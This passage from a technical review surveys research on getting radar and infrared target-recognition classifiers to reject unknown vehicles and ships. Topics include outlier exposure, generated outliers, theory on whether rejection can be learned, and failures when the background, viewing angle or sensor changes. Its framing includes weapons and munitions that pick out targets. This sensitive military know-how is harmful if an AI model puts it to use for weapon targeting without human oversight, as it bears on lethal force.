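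The two designs have not been compared directly on these data. Safaei and colleagues' checks had an AUROC of 0.93 with the ranges combined, and SCOUR had 0.79 to 0.90, but the vehicles and image sizes differed. Thresholds on softmax or the highest logit reached 0.89 to 0.92 in Safaei and colleagues' test, while Good Classifier, which works similarly, reached only 0.53 to 0.80 in the SCOUR test. The test set-up seems to affect the result at least as much as the choice of method.

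Limited access to the data restricts how many groups can repeat the work. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) calls the DSIAC collection the only public mid-wave infrared data and says that only researchers in NATO countries can obtain it. The restriction may be looser, since Safdar's group is based mainly in Pakistan. Other mid-wave images are public, but in most of them the targets are too small or of too few types for a test that withholds vehicle classes.

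- SIRST, which *Asymmetric Contextual Modulation for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2020) introduced, has 427 images and puts every target in one category.
- SIRST-UAVB has 3,000 mid-wave images but only two classes, drones and birds, according to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026). Withholding one would leave a library of one.
- Another collection in the same survey has 1,053 mid-wave images of small objects in three classes, enough for two known classes and one unknown.

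Recent infrared work on other data has not filled the gap. Of the 18 papers listed in SPIE's *Automatic Target Recognition XXXV* (2025), the proceedings of a leading conference, only SCOUR mentions rejecting unknown objects in its title. *Enhancing Multi-modal Automatic Target Recognition using Out-of-Distribution Exploitation (MATRODE)* (Guo, 2025) combines infrared with cameras, radar, radio and sound, but its stated problem is that recognisers perform worse on unfamiliar data, and its abstract reports no rejection rate.

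Researchers are still developing class-specific checks outside infrared. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, address unknown objects that closely resemble a known class, as a T-62 resembles a T-72. Their method checks whether there is enough evidence to accept the object as a member of the proposed class. It uses statistics from known examples to decide how to weigh class-specific evidence against more general evidence. They report far fewer confident false acceptances at the same rate of rejecting known objects. They tested the method on photographs of birds, aircraft and everyday objects, which contain much more detail than an infrared image of a vehicle 25 pixels long.

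## Training on examples of what is not a target

Most of the rejection methods described so far train only on known vehicles, so nothing in training controls the network's confidence about anything else. In outlier exposure, engineers also train the network to give low confidence to images of objects outside the library, called outliers. They hope that the network will then also give low confidence to unknown objects that were not in the training data.

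### The outlier loss

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

*L* = average of [−ln *p_y*] over known images + λ × average of [−(1/*K*) Σ ln *pₖ*] over outliers

Here *p_y* is the probability of the right class, *K* is the number of known classes, and λ sets the weight given to the outliers. The second term is lowest at the uniform target, where the network gives every known class the same probability, 1/*K*.

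The unknown vehicle in the softmax example had logits of 4, −1 and −2, which gave the first class a probability of 0.991. If engineers use the vehicle's image as an outlier in training, its term in the loss is 3.68. Equal probabilities would reduce the term to 1.10, the minimum for three classes, so training pulls the three logits together.

Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images, which had a negligible effect on accuracy. They took networks already trained on the known classes and trained them for ten more passes with outliers added. The system can still reject objects by comparing the highest softmax probability with a threshold, so the method adds no computation during use. Networks trained instead to assign outliers to an extra "unknown" class were worse at rejecting unfamiliar objects.

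For a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the outliers came from a web collection of 80 million images, with every CIFAR image removed. The network was then tested on unfamiliar images from other sources. At a threshold that rejected 95% of these, the original network also rejected 34.9% of known images. Outlier exposure reduced this to 9.5% and raised AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978.

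On a mixture of known and unfamiliar images, adding outlier exposure to temperature scaling also gave better calibration than temperature scaling alone.

### What makes an outlier useful

Adding random noise to images is the easiest way to make outliers, but when Hendrycks and colleagues used such images in training, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other kinds of outliers.

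Images from a generative adversarial network (GAN) did slightly better. A GAN trains one network to produce artificial images and another to tell them from real ones. On CIFAR-10, training with GAN images as outliers raised AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896, and further training with real photographs raised it to 0.972.

The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from 10, 30 and 50 classes of a related collection, CIFAR-100. They scored detection with a measure that combines the share of unfamiliar images caught with the share of alarms that are right. The score rose from 78.5% with 10 classes to 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Using only 50,000 images from the web collection, instead of all of it, made almost no difference.

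Outliers can also be too easy: if they differ from the known data in some obvious way, the network can satisfy the loss by learning only that difference. In tests on text, making the outliers more like the known data significantly improved detection. A radar network could make a similar mistake if all its outliers came from another sensor with a different image grain. But giving more weight to the hardest outliers made simple anomalies such as noise slightly harder to detect, so a good collection probably needs both easy and hard outliers.

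### Ships as outliers for tanks

In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Inkawhich (2023) of the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested outlier exposure on radar classifiers with very few labelled images. The study addresses the case where an army has perhaps five or 25 images of each vehicle instead of hundreds.

Inkawhich first gathered about 100,000 unlabelled radar chips from eight public collections. Ships or ship-like objects appear in 90% of them, and none shows an MSTAR vehicle. He used SimCLR to train a network to extract general radar features from these chips. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give both copies similar features, and to give different images dissimilar features. He then froze the network and trained a small classifier on its features, using the few labelled MSTAR images.

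He also used the 100,000 chips as the outliers when training the classifier, so outlier exposure required no extra data. He set λ to 0.5 and used the highest softmax probability at a temperature of 100 as the rejection score.

For the rejection tests, Inkawhich repeatedly drew seven MSTAR vehicles at random as the known classes and withheld the other three. He also tried handwritten digits, random noise and simulated vehicles matched to the MSTAR radar conditions. None of these test images was among the training outliers. The table gives the average AUROC with 25 labelled images per class.

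| Unknown objects | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.213 | 0.995 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.222 | 0.958 |
| Simulated vehicles, "roads" set | 0.683 | 0.973 |
| Simulated vehicles, "medium" set | 0.612 | 0.936 |
| Simulated vehicles, "grass" set | 0.525 | 0.872 |
| Withheld MSTAR vehicles | 0.817 | 0.840 |

When trained without outliers, the classifier was usually more confident about noise than about real targets. Its AUROC of 0.213 means that a randomly chosen noise image scored higher than a randomly chosen image of a known vehicle almost four times in five. More labelled images made this worse, as the AUROC had been 0.421 with one image per class. Inkawhich calls the behaviour surprising and leaves it for later study. One possible reason is that ReLU networks tend to become more confident far from their training data, as Hein and colleagues described.

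Outlier exposure almost eliminated these errors, but it did little to help the classifier reject the withheld military vehicles. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepts 95% of known vehicles would also accept about 64% of the withheld ones without outlier exposure and 59% with it.

Adding images of the known vehicles helped far more than outlier exposure. Without any outliers, increasing the labelled images per class from one to 25 raised the AUROC for withheld vehicles from 0.541 to 0.817. Outlier exposure added 2 to 6 points at each number of images. The standard MSTAR training set has hundreds of images per vehicle, so a network trained on all of it might exceed 0.84.

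The choice of outliers probably explains much of the difference between the rows. A classifier can assign low confidence to ships by learning how they differ from land vehicles, but this does not help it distinguish a T-62 from a T-72. The frozen features may also lack the detail needed to tell the tanks apart, because the network learned them mostly from ships.

The effect on naming known vehicles was small. With ten vehicles and 25 images of each, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 89.3%. With five images of each, it rose from 59.2% to 60.5%.

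### Known vehicles from a steeper angle

Inkawhich also took a classifier trained with outliers on vehicles seen at a depression angle of 17° and compared its scores for three groups of images. Known vehicles seen at 15° scored high and withheld vehicles scored low, so a threshold could separate most of them. But known vehicles seen at 30° scored in about the same range as the withheld ones.

No single threshold can separate the withheld vehicles from the known vehicles seen at the steeper angle. A threshold high enough to reject most of the withheld vehicles would also reject most of those known vehicles, and lowering it enough to accept them would let many withheld vehicles through. Inkawhich concludes that this design cannot classify both familiar and steeper views accurately while also reliably rejecting unknown vehicles.

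The threshold would reject many vehicles that the classifier could still name correctly. In a separate test with four known vehicles and 25 images of each, the version trained with outliers named 81.0% of the 30° images correctly, and the version trained without them named 82.0%.

Inkawhich shows these scores only for the classifier trained with outliers, so the comparison does not show whether outlier exposure caused the problem or failed to solve it. The loss covers no known vehicles at new angles and no unknown vehicles that resemble them, so it gives the network no way to learn to tell them apart. It rewards high confidence near the training images and low confidence on the outlier pool, and a tank at a new angle belongs to neither group.

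Inkawhich (2021) was more optimistic in his earlier dissertation, *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods*, reporting that systems built around outlier exposure could reach high accuracy in changed conditions and reliably reject closely related unknown types. Some of the disagreement may arise because the dissertation used a stronger form of training and the later work had far fewer labelled images. High accuracy at a new angle also doesn't guarantee a high score there, as the 30° results show.

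### Adversarial outlier exposure

The stronger form comes from Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*. Adversarial outlier exposure changes each training image slightly, in whichever way makes the network's answer worst, before calculating the loss:

*L* = average of max over δ of [−ln *p_y*(*x* + δ)] + λ × average of max over δ of [−(1/*K*) Σ ln *pₖ*(*x̃* + δ)]

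Here *x* is a known image, *x̃* is an outlier, and δ is a change to the pixels no larger than a fixed limit ε. For a known tank, the algorithm searches for the change that most lowers the probability of the right class. For a ship, it searches for the change that makes the probabilities least equal, for example by making the network confident that the ship is a tank. The network then has to be unsure about the altered ship too, so each outlier covers a small region instead of a single point. The search makes training considerably slower.

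Inkawhich and colleagues report that, on the SAMPLE data, the method nearly doubled the baseline's detection performance in key settings and did especially well when all the training images were simulated. Doubling performance can still leave a high error rate. If a baseline rejected 20% of unknown vehicles, for instance, a system that rejected twice as many would still accept 60% of them.

In *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the approach with far fewer outliers and gave results for individual vehicles. They used 2,048 ship images, compared with 59,535 in the 2021 work, and 443 images of other military targets, including tanks and guns, from their own small radar. Only 10% of the training images of known vehicles were measured, and the rest were simulated.

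They withheld one SAMPLE vehicle at a time from training and set the threshold to accept 95% of images of the known vehicles. The system rejected only 19% of images of the withheld M548, a tracked carrier, and 23% of images of the withheld T-72, accepting the rest as known vehicles.

Geng and colleagues then added 1,146 images of the D7 bulldozer and the ZIL-131 truck to the outliers. The average rejection rate rose by four percentage points. The rates for the M548 and T-72 were among those that rose, but the rate for the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun fell by about eight points. They suggest that outliers that closely resemble the known vehicles can make it harder for the network to learn what makes an object unknown.

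The result also depended on which vehicles remained in the library. SAMPLE contains two trucks, the M548 and the wheeled M35. The system rejected nearly 100% of the images of the trucks when Geng and colleagues withheld both, but only 19% of the M548 images when they withheld the M548 alone, possibly because the network misclassified the M548 as the M35. An army that adds a truck to its library may therefore make other trucks harder to reject.

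More measured images helped, and when they made up at least half of the training set, AUROC exceeded 0.98 in every test that withheld three vehicles. Inkawhich's AUROC was 0.84, but his classifier had only 25 images per class and his outliers were mostly ships. The higher AUROC also shows that withheld vehicles are not always hard to reject when the test images closely match the training images.

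The high rejection rates fell when the background changed. When trained only on measured images, without the American M1 tank, the system rejected 98.7% of M1 images while accepting 95% of known vehicles. After Geng and colleagues replaced the terrain around five of the known vehicles in the test images, the rejection rate fell to 20.6%. Training on varied backgrounds brought it back up to 86.6%. Training on more views of the known vehicles might similarly reduce the problem Inkawhich found at steeper angles.

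Image processing may also make some rejections easier. Geng and colleagues tested two versions of the same five unlisted vehicle types, one generated from the original radar data and one downloaded from a blog. The downloaded version, which had blurred shadows and some of the background removed, was easier for the system to reject.

Researchers outside radar are still developing outlier exposure. *Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (2025) describes the leading detection methods as largely based on it.

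### Unknowns made from known vehicles

If suitable outliers aren't available, engineers can try to generate them. Gao, Huang and colleagues did this in *A Comprehensive Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition in SAR Targets* (2025). They fitted a multivariate normal distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, and used it to generate low-probability points near the boundaries between classes. They added noise to these points and trained the network to treat them as unknown. They report significantly better results than existing methods on several radar datasets.

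Low-probability points are useful because they lie at the edge of what the known vehicles look like, where a network trained on ships has no training examples. But if the network's features place an unknown T-62 in the middle of the T-72 cluster, a generator that avoids high-probability regions will never produce a point like it.

A simpler method mixes the features of two known vehicles. If a BMP-2 has features of (4, 0) and a bulldozer has (0, 4), an equal mixture has (2, 2), and the network is trained to classify that point as unknown. Radar researchers tried this on MSTAR with nine known vehicles and the ZSU-23-4 withheld. Tightening the known clusters before mixing raised the share of ZSU-23-4 images recognised as unknown from 45% to 77%, but also caused more errors on known vehicles.

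Further training to protect the known classes brought overall accuracy to 90.3%. A closed-set network that never rejected anything had reached 87.5% on the same test, because only about one image in nine showed the unknown vehicle. The gain was therefore only 2.8 percentage points, even though the system's treatment of the unknown vehicle changed completely.

In *Threshold-Free Adaptive Open-Set Classifier for SAR Target Recognition*, Li, Ren and colleagues use a GAN and aim to avoid setting a rejection threshold. A network with an "unknown" class does not need a threshold, because it can reject an object whenever that class scores highest. The balance between rejecting targets and accepting non-targets then depends on the training data and the weights in the loss, which are harder to adjust in the field than a threshold.

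### Finding outliers in practice

*Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition* (Sisti and Bennette, 2022) compares ways of obtaining outliers for overhead photographs and radar images. It divides open-set methods into those that need a suitable feature space already in place and those that learn one. Finding a suitable space is difficult, so the network often has to learn it. Outliers can help with this, in addition to lowering confidence. A network trained to distinguish tanks from trucks, sheds and trees, as well as one type of tank from another, may learn features it would otherwise ignore.

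A related study listed by SPIE uses images from DOTA, a general collection of aerial photographs, as outliers for a ship-type classifier. It also explores ways to reduce how much labelling experts have to do.

For outliers, a radar developer could use the false alarms of an ordinary prescreener, such as the buildings and trees in the AdaptSAPS clutter chips. These come from the same sensor as the targets and resemble what the classifier will receive in use. Someone would still have to check them for targets, because training on an unlabelled collection that includes a few T-72s teaches the network to assign low confidence to a real target.

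The best source of non-target examples may be the place where the system operates. Inkawhich's dissertation describes a system that collects images during deployment, sorts them into libraries of known and unknown objects, and updates the network with them. This suits a drone or aircraft that returns to base. A single-use munition cannot be updated with images from its own flight, although its makers could train it on images that other aircraft have collected.

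### When rejection can be learned at all

Unknown vehicles that resemble known ones have been the hardest case in nearly every test. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a better algorithm could solve this. The paper extends work they first published in 2022 and proves that under some conditions no algorithm can succeed in general.

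In their definition, an algorithm receives *n* training images of known objects and none of unknown ones. It must produce a rule that names known objects and rejects the rest. Rejection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

E[*R*(rule learned) − lowest possible *R*] ≤ ε(*n*), with ε(*n*) falling to zero as *n* grows.

*R* is the average error on the mixture of known and unknown objects the network encounters in use, and the lowest possible *R* is the best that any rule available to the network could achieve. The same ε(*n*) has to hold for every combination of known and unknown objects under consideration, so the algorithm can't rely on a lucky choice of unknowns.

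Fang and colleagues show that learning requires a "linear condition". If α is the share of unknown objects, then for every α,

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on knowns + α × lowest error on unknowns.

This means one rule must be able to do as well on both groups together as separate rules could on each group alone.

Overlap between the groups breaks the condition. Suppose that a sensor gives one number, that half of the known vehicles measure 1 and half measure 2, and that half of the unknown vehicles measure 2 and half measure 3. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on known vehicles, and a rule that rejects everything makes none on unknown ones, so the right side of the equation is zero. But any rule must either accept or reject an object that measures 2. If 10% of objects are unknown, accepting it gives an error rate of 5% and rejecting it gives 45%. If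 90% are unknown, accepting it gives 45% and rejecting it gives 5%. The training images are identical in both cases, so the algorithm can't learn from them which choice is better.

Fang and colleagues prove that rejection is not learnable if any combination of known and unknown objects is possible. The only exception is a network whose training can't meaningfully change what it accepts and rejects. They prove a similar result for AUROC, so the difficulty doesn't come only from setting a threshold.

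Even if no known object ever looks identical to an unknown one, rejection remains unlearnable for rules of limited flexibility that can accept infinitely many different inputs. Such rules cannot separate known from unknown objects in every possible arrangement. For ordinary fully connected networks, rejection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Digital images meet that condition, but a 64 × 64 image with 256 grey levels has 256^4096 possible versions, a number with nearly 10,000 digits. The guarantee is therefore probably of little use to a radar engineer.

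The theory is more encouraging when unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that a classifier can learn to reject such images. Inkawhich's experiments are consistent with this, since noise and handwritten digits were easy to reject after outlier training, but withheld military vehicles were not. The theorems do not apply directly to his method because they assume training on known objects alone. Outliers supply some information about unknown objects, but only about those similar to the outliers.

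Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that these results are too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. Fang and colleagues require one learning rate that holds for every case. Garov and Chaudhuri show that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learning, where the number of training images needed can vary from case to case. They also provide algorithms for the cases where learning is possible.

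Their result is hard to apply in practice, because the number of images needed may depend on objects that nobody has seen. In the overlap example, where a T-62 and a T-72 produce the same image at the sensor's resolution, more images will not help the network tell them apart.

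## When the scene, the sensor or the viewing angle changes

Withheld-class tests change the vehicle and keep almost everything else the same. In the field, a known vehicle may stand on different ground, or another radar may record it from a steeper angle. In radar tests, an unfamiliar-looking image has been a weak sign that the classifier will get it wrong, though engineers often treat it as a warning. Detectors of unfamiliar images flagged many that the network classified correctly and passed many that it misclassified.

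### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, separate two tasks that researchers often merge. An out-of-distribution detector should reject every input that comes from a different distribution than the training data. An error detector should reject every input outside the network's scope, which is the set of inputs that it names correctly:

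scope of *f* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's output and Ω(*x*) is the correct output. The scope is specific to each network, so retraining the network on the same images can change it.

For objects of unknown classes, rejection is always right. For known vehicles, the two tasks can disagree in two ways.

| Known vehicle | Network names it correctly | Network misnames it |
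|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar, so the system accepts it | Correct acceptance | False reassurance |
| Looks unfamiliar, so the system rejects it | Needless rejection | Useful rejection |

Needless rejection makes a weapon miss a real target, and false reassurance could let it accept a truck, which is a listed class, after the network has misclassified it as a tank.

Guérin and colleagues illustrate the problem by brightening photographs. A network trained on CIFAR-10 classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. Suppose a system receives 1,000 original images and 1,000 brightened by a factor of 2, and a detector flags exactly the brightened ones. That detector is perfect by the usual standard, even though it rejects 804 images that the network would have classified correctly and accepts 63 that it misclassifies.

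They also tested six rejection methods on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, including new classes, changed conditions and images altered to deceive a network. They report that very good results at spotting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety and did not show which method was best at catching errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns camera-assisted aircraft landing, also distinguishes between spotting unfamiliar images and catching errors.

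Some researchers conclude that a detector should flag only new classes and that classifiers should learn to cope with every change of condition. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) disagrees because some changes leave the classifier with no sensible answer even though the class is known. A tank almost entirely hidden by a net would be one example. In that paper's experiments, naturally occurring artefacts in the images substantially reduced accuracy, which is a good reason to flag them. Guérin and colleagues could accept that reason, since they too want to reject images that the network gets wrong.

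*TrustLoRA* (2025) describes an ideal system that accepts only correct classifications of known classes and rejects both images of new classes and misclassified images from changed conditions. The paper calls this quite difficult and notes that earlier work on rejection did not consider changed conditions.

### Fifty networks trained on simulated radar images

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) from the US Navy, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the company Dynetics tested whether unfamiliarity predicts errors on radar images. They trained 50 copies of a small network, ResNet-20, to identify the ten SAMPLE vehicles, starting each copy from different random weights.

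The networks trained on 806 simulated images, with fresh random noise added to every image during training. The noise had a standard deviation of 1.2 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. This severely altered the images but made the networks far better at classifying real, measured ones. Without the noise, they classified only 11–26% of a set of measured images correctly.

Rainey and colleagues then applied the nearest-neighbour method to features from the second-to-last layer, using noisy simulated images as the reference set. They set the threshold so that about 1% of familiar images would exceed it. The table gives the ranges for four networks that they chose to cover both good and bad performance.

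| Test images | Number | Flagged as outliers | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 10,000 | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 1,345 | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured, similar angles | 1,345 | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured, from 30° above the horizontal | 114 | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 7,200 | 100% | No right answer |
| Pure noise | 7,200 | 100% | No right answer |

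The clean simulated images looked much less familiar to the detector than the measured ones, yet the networks named them more accurately. More than half of these "outliers" were the images from which the software had made the noisy training set. In one network, the detector flagged 1,238 of the 1,345 clean images. The network had named 91.7% of the flagged images correctly, compared with 83.2% of the 107 unflagged ones, so in this case flagged images were slightly more likely to be named correctly.

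Measured images are closer to what a weapon's sensor would record. The next table shows, based on the published percentages, what would happen if each of the four networks rejected every flagged image.

| Network | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong | Rejected, right | Rejected, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 716 | 223 | 212 | 194 |
| B | 794 | 143 | 280 | 128 |
| C | 937 | 195 | 154 | 59 |
| D | 837 | 76 | 336 | 96 |

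The networks misnamed between 8% (network D) and 24% (network A) of the images that the detector passed as familiar. For D, rejection would remove 96 of the 172 errors but also 336 correct answers. All four networks correctly named more than half of the rejected images.

The detector did better than chance on these images. Every network was 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on the measured images the detector flagged than on those it passed. Unfamiliarity was therefore somewhat useful for predicting errors within one set of images, but much less useful for comparing sets, which an engineer would need to do to decide whether to trust a classifier in a new place.

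Rainey and colleagues also tested whether, across all 50 networks, those that classed more of a set as familiar were more accurate on it. The correlation was 0.36 for the measured images, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in accuracy. It was 0.26 for the clean simulated images, which could be due to chance, and 0.02 for the images taken from 30°. They conclude that the detector is not a good proxy for accuracy.

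On the 30° images, the share of outliers had little to do with accuracy. Network D had the largest share of outliers, 96%, and also the highest accuracy, 81%. Across all 50 networks, average accuracy per class ranged from 11% to 96%, although the networks differed only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. The set has only 114 images of two vehicle types, so the exact figures are uncertain.

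Rainey and colleagues chose the noise level using 539 of the measured images, so the reported accuracy on the measured set is probably a little too high. They included no vehicles from outside the library, so the detector's perfect scores on photographs and noise don't show whether it would flag a truck that was missing from the library. Adding clean simulated images to the reference set would probably remove many of the needless flags, but the engineers would have to know in advance which harmless changes to include.

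Li and colleagues suggest what may be the reason for these results, which is that a distance adds up differences in every feature, though only some matter for a given task. Using photographs, they kept only the directions in feature space that best separated one set of unknown images from the known ones. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one set of unknown images made detection worse on others. In the radar test, removing the noise probably moved the features a long way in directions that hardly affected the predicted class.

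### Recognition with the vehicle removed

The ground around a vehicle should not affect how a classifier labels it, but Shaya's experiment with blanked-out MSTAR images showed that it does. Shaya ran the same test on ATRNet-STAR, which Liu and colleagues built to replace MSTAR. The newer dataset's varied scenes might have been expected to weaken the link between vehicle and ground.

He blanked out an 80 × 80 pixel square around the vehicle in each 128 × 128 image, then trained and tested a network on what was left. He also did the reverse, keeping only the square. The last column of the table comes from a harder split, in which the network trained on sandstone and bare soil and was tested on city, factory and woodland.

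| What the network sees | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The network still classified 63.3% of the ATRNet-STAR images correctly when a blank square replaced the vehicle, about 25 times the rate of guessing. A network given only the square's position classified 5.2% correctly, so the vehicle's placement in the image explains little of that accuracy.

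The dataset's standard split probably explains more, because it assigns images to training and testing at random. Shaya warns that images of one vehicle from neighbouring headings are near-duplicates, so many test images may show the same patch of ground as a training image. Shadows long enough to extend beyond the square could also reveal something about the vehicle, but they are unlikely to be the main cause because they would still be there in a new scene, where background-only accuracy fell to 6.9%.

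The background accounts for only part of the failure in the new scenes. Training and testing the network on the vehicle alone raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%, with gains in all three scenes, but more than two-thirds of the answers were still wrong.

Shaya then tested SARATR-X, a radar foundation model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images by hiding parts of each image and training the network to fill them in. His first network had been pretrained on photographs. The two were about equally accurate on the standard splits when given the whole image. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X was more accurate by 5.9 points on MSTAR and 4.2 points on ATRNet-STAR. SARATR-X had therefore learned more from the background than the first network had, a difference that their accuracy on whole images did not show.

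He suggests that a network learns a lot about terrain by filling in hidden parts of it, but he has not tested this. In the new scenes, SARATR-X reached 16.8%, six points below the other network. That ranking is unreliable, because the order was reversed in Liu and colleagues' own tests. Both networks performed poorly in both sets of tests when the scene changed.

### What background cues do to withheld-class tests

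Shaya's results affect how to read the rejection figures from MSTAR, although he did not test rejection. A withheld vehicle probably stands on slightly different ground from the known ones, so a score may depend on the ground instead of the vehicle.

As an extreme case, suppose each of ten vehicle types appears in its own field, and a network trained on seven of the types learns only the fields. It would reject all three withheld types because their fields are new, and its AUROC would be 1. In use, it would accept a bus parked in one of the seven fields and reject a tank of a known type in a new field.

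A withheld-class test would not expose these errors, because it covers only two of the four possible combinations.

| | Ground like that in training | Different ground |
|---|---|---|
| Known vehicle | In the usual test | Missing from the usual test |
| Unknown vehicle | Missing from the usual test | In the usual test |

Real data are less extreme. A classifier given only the background misidentified the MSTAR vehicle about a quarter of the time, so the fields must look alike to some degree, and an unknown vehicle on familiar-looking ground would be harder to reject. Background cues could therefore raise or lower a published AUROC, but they seem more likely to raise it on MSTAR, where the ground carries so much information about the class.

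Geng and colleagues provide some direct evidence. Their system rejected far fewer M1 tanks after they replaced the terrain around some of the known vehicles. Shaya's two controls could supply more. In the first, researchers would blank out the vehicles, run the rejection method on what remains and report the AUROC. A value near 0.5 would mean the ground does not help, and a high value would mean at least part of the published score could come from it. In the second, they would paste known and unknown vehicles onto the same backgrounds, which would fill the two missing cells of the table.

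### A library with gaps at some angles

A change of viewing angle alters the image of the vehicle itself, because shadows change length and different parts of the body reflect the radar. In another experiment on ATRNet-STAR, Shaya trained each network on 230 images per class, varied the depression angles of those images, and tested at angles absent from the training set. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

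Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. With a test angle of 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0%, and training at both 15° and 30° gave 63.9%, because half the images then came from the less useful angle. More images at every angle might have changed this. In the standard MSTAR test, the training and test angles differ by only 2°.

Real libraries usually have images of some vehicles at a given angle and none of others. Shaya imitated this by training on two angles and leaving ten of the 40 types out of the second. The total number of images per type stayed the same. He repeated the test with a different ten types left out each time, until every type had been left out once. The figures below are for tests at the second angle.

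| Angles in training | Accuracy if no type has images at the second angle | Types missing there | Types present there | Missing types named as a type that was present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° and 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° and 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

With the largest gap, adding images of the other 30 types cut accuracy on the missing ten from 22.4% to 9.0%. In the last row, about 98% of the wrong answers were types that had images at 60°, compared with 77% if wrong answers were random. Shaya's explanation is that the network uses a steep view as a clue to the class. Every training image taken from 60° belonged to one of the 30 types, so the network learned to choose among them whenever an image looked steep.

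An operator might not notice the problem, because the network does reasonably well on the other types at that angle. The missing types are in the library, so an army that checked only the list of names would believe it had covered them.

Shaya describes the errors as confident identifications, but he reports no confidence scores, so it is unclear whether a rejection threshold would have caught them. The experiment was also limited to civilian vehicles, three pairs of angles and one network design.

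He proposes a rule that does not depend on the network. Because the radar's angle is known, the system can calculate the gap between that angle and the nearest training image for each candidate class, and refer the object to an analyst if the gap is large. This would catch the worst cases in the table, but it would also reject correct answers. At a gap of 15°, between 30° and 45°, the network was still right about 69% of the time. The rule has the same trade-off as the scores in Inkawhich's test, where known vehicles at a steeper angle looked like unknown ones.

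### Ships seen by two different radars

Ship datasets allow tests in which the whole sensor changes. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) uses FUSARShip, from the Chinese satellite GF-3, with a resolution of about 1.5 metres, and OpenSARShip, from the European Sentinel-1, with a resolution of about 20 metres. A ship 200 metres long therefore spans about 130 resolution cells in FUSARShip and ten in OpenSARShip.

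They froze six pretrained networks and trained a small classifier on the features of each to tell apart cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. Because cargo ships dominate both sets, they report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that common classes count no more than rare ones. Random guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 33.3%.

When networks were trained and tested on the same dataset, the best balanced accuracy was 73.4% on FUSARShip and 53.2% on OpenSARShip. The best result was 45.6% after training on FUSARShip and testing on OpenSARShip, and 33.3% in the other direction. The network that scored 33.3% classified almost every ship as a cargo ship. Its ordinary accuracy was still 64.5% because about that share of the ships were cargo ships.

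Awais and colleagues ran separate tests within each dataset, withholding one ship class at a time. The table gives the AUROC for the softmax score and for the distance to the nearest class average. Each figure is from the best of the six networks, chosen after seeing the results, so an engineer should expect a lower AUROC.

| Withheld class | FUSARShip: softmax | FUSARShip: distance | OpenSARShip: softmax | OpenSARShip: distance |
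|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Fishing | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Tanker | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Distance scores rejected unknown tankers well in images from one radar but no better than chance in images from the other. Awais and colleagues recommend distance scores over softmax for rejecting unknown ships, and distance did better in four of the six cases. But the tanker results suggest that an engineer who chooses a score using one radar would need to retest it on another.

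The study also measured how well distance to the nearest class average separated right answers from wrong ones on known ships. Within a single dataset, the AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.57 across the networks, which is close to guessing. Between datasets it ranged from 0.35 to 0.76. Prithvi had the highest value when trained on FUSARShip and tested on OpenSARShip, where distance gave fair warning of errors. With the datasets swapped, Prithvi's AUROC fell to 0.45, which made distance useless as a warning. Freezing the pretrained networks may have contributed to the weak results, since further training on radar images could have produced better features.

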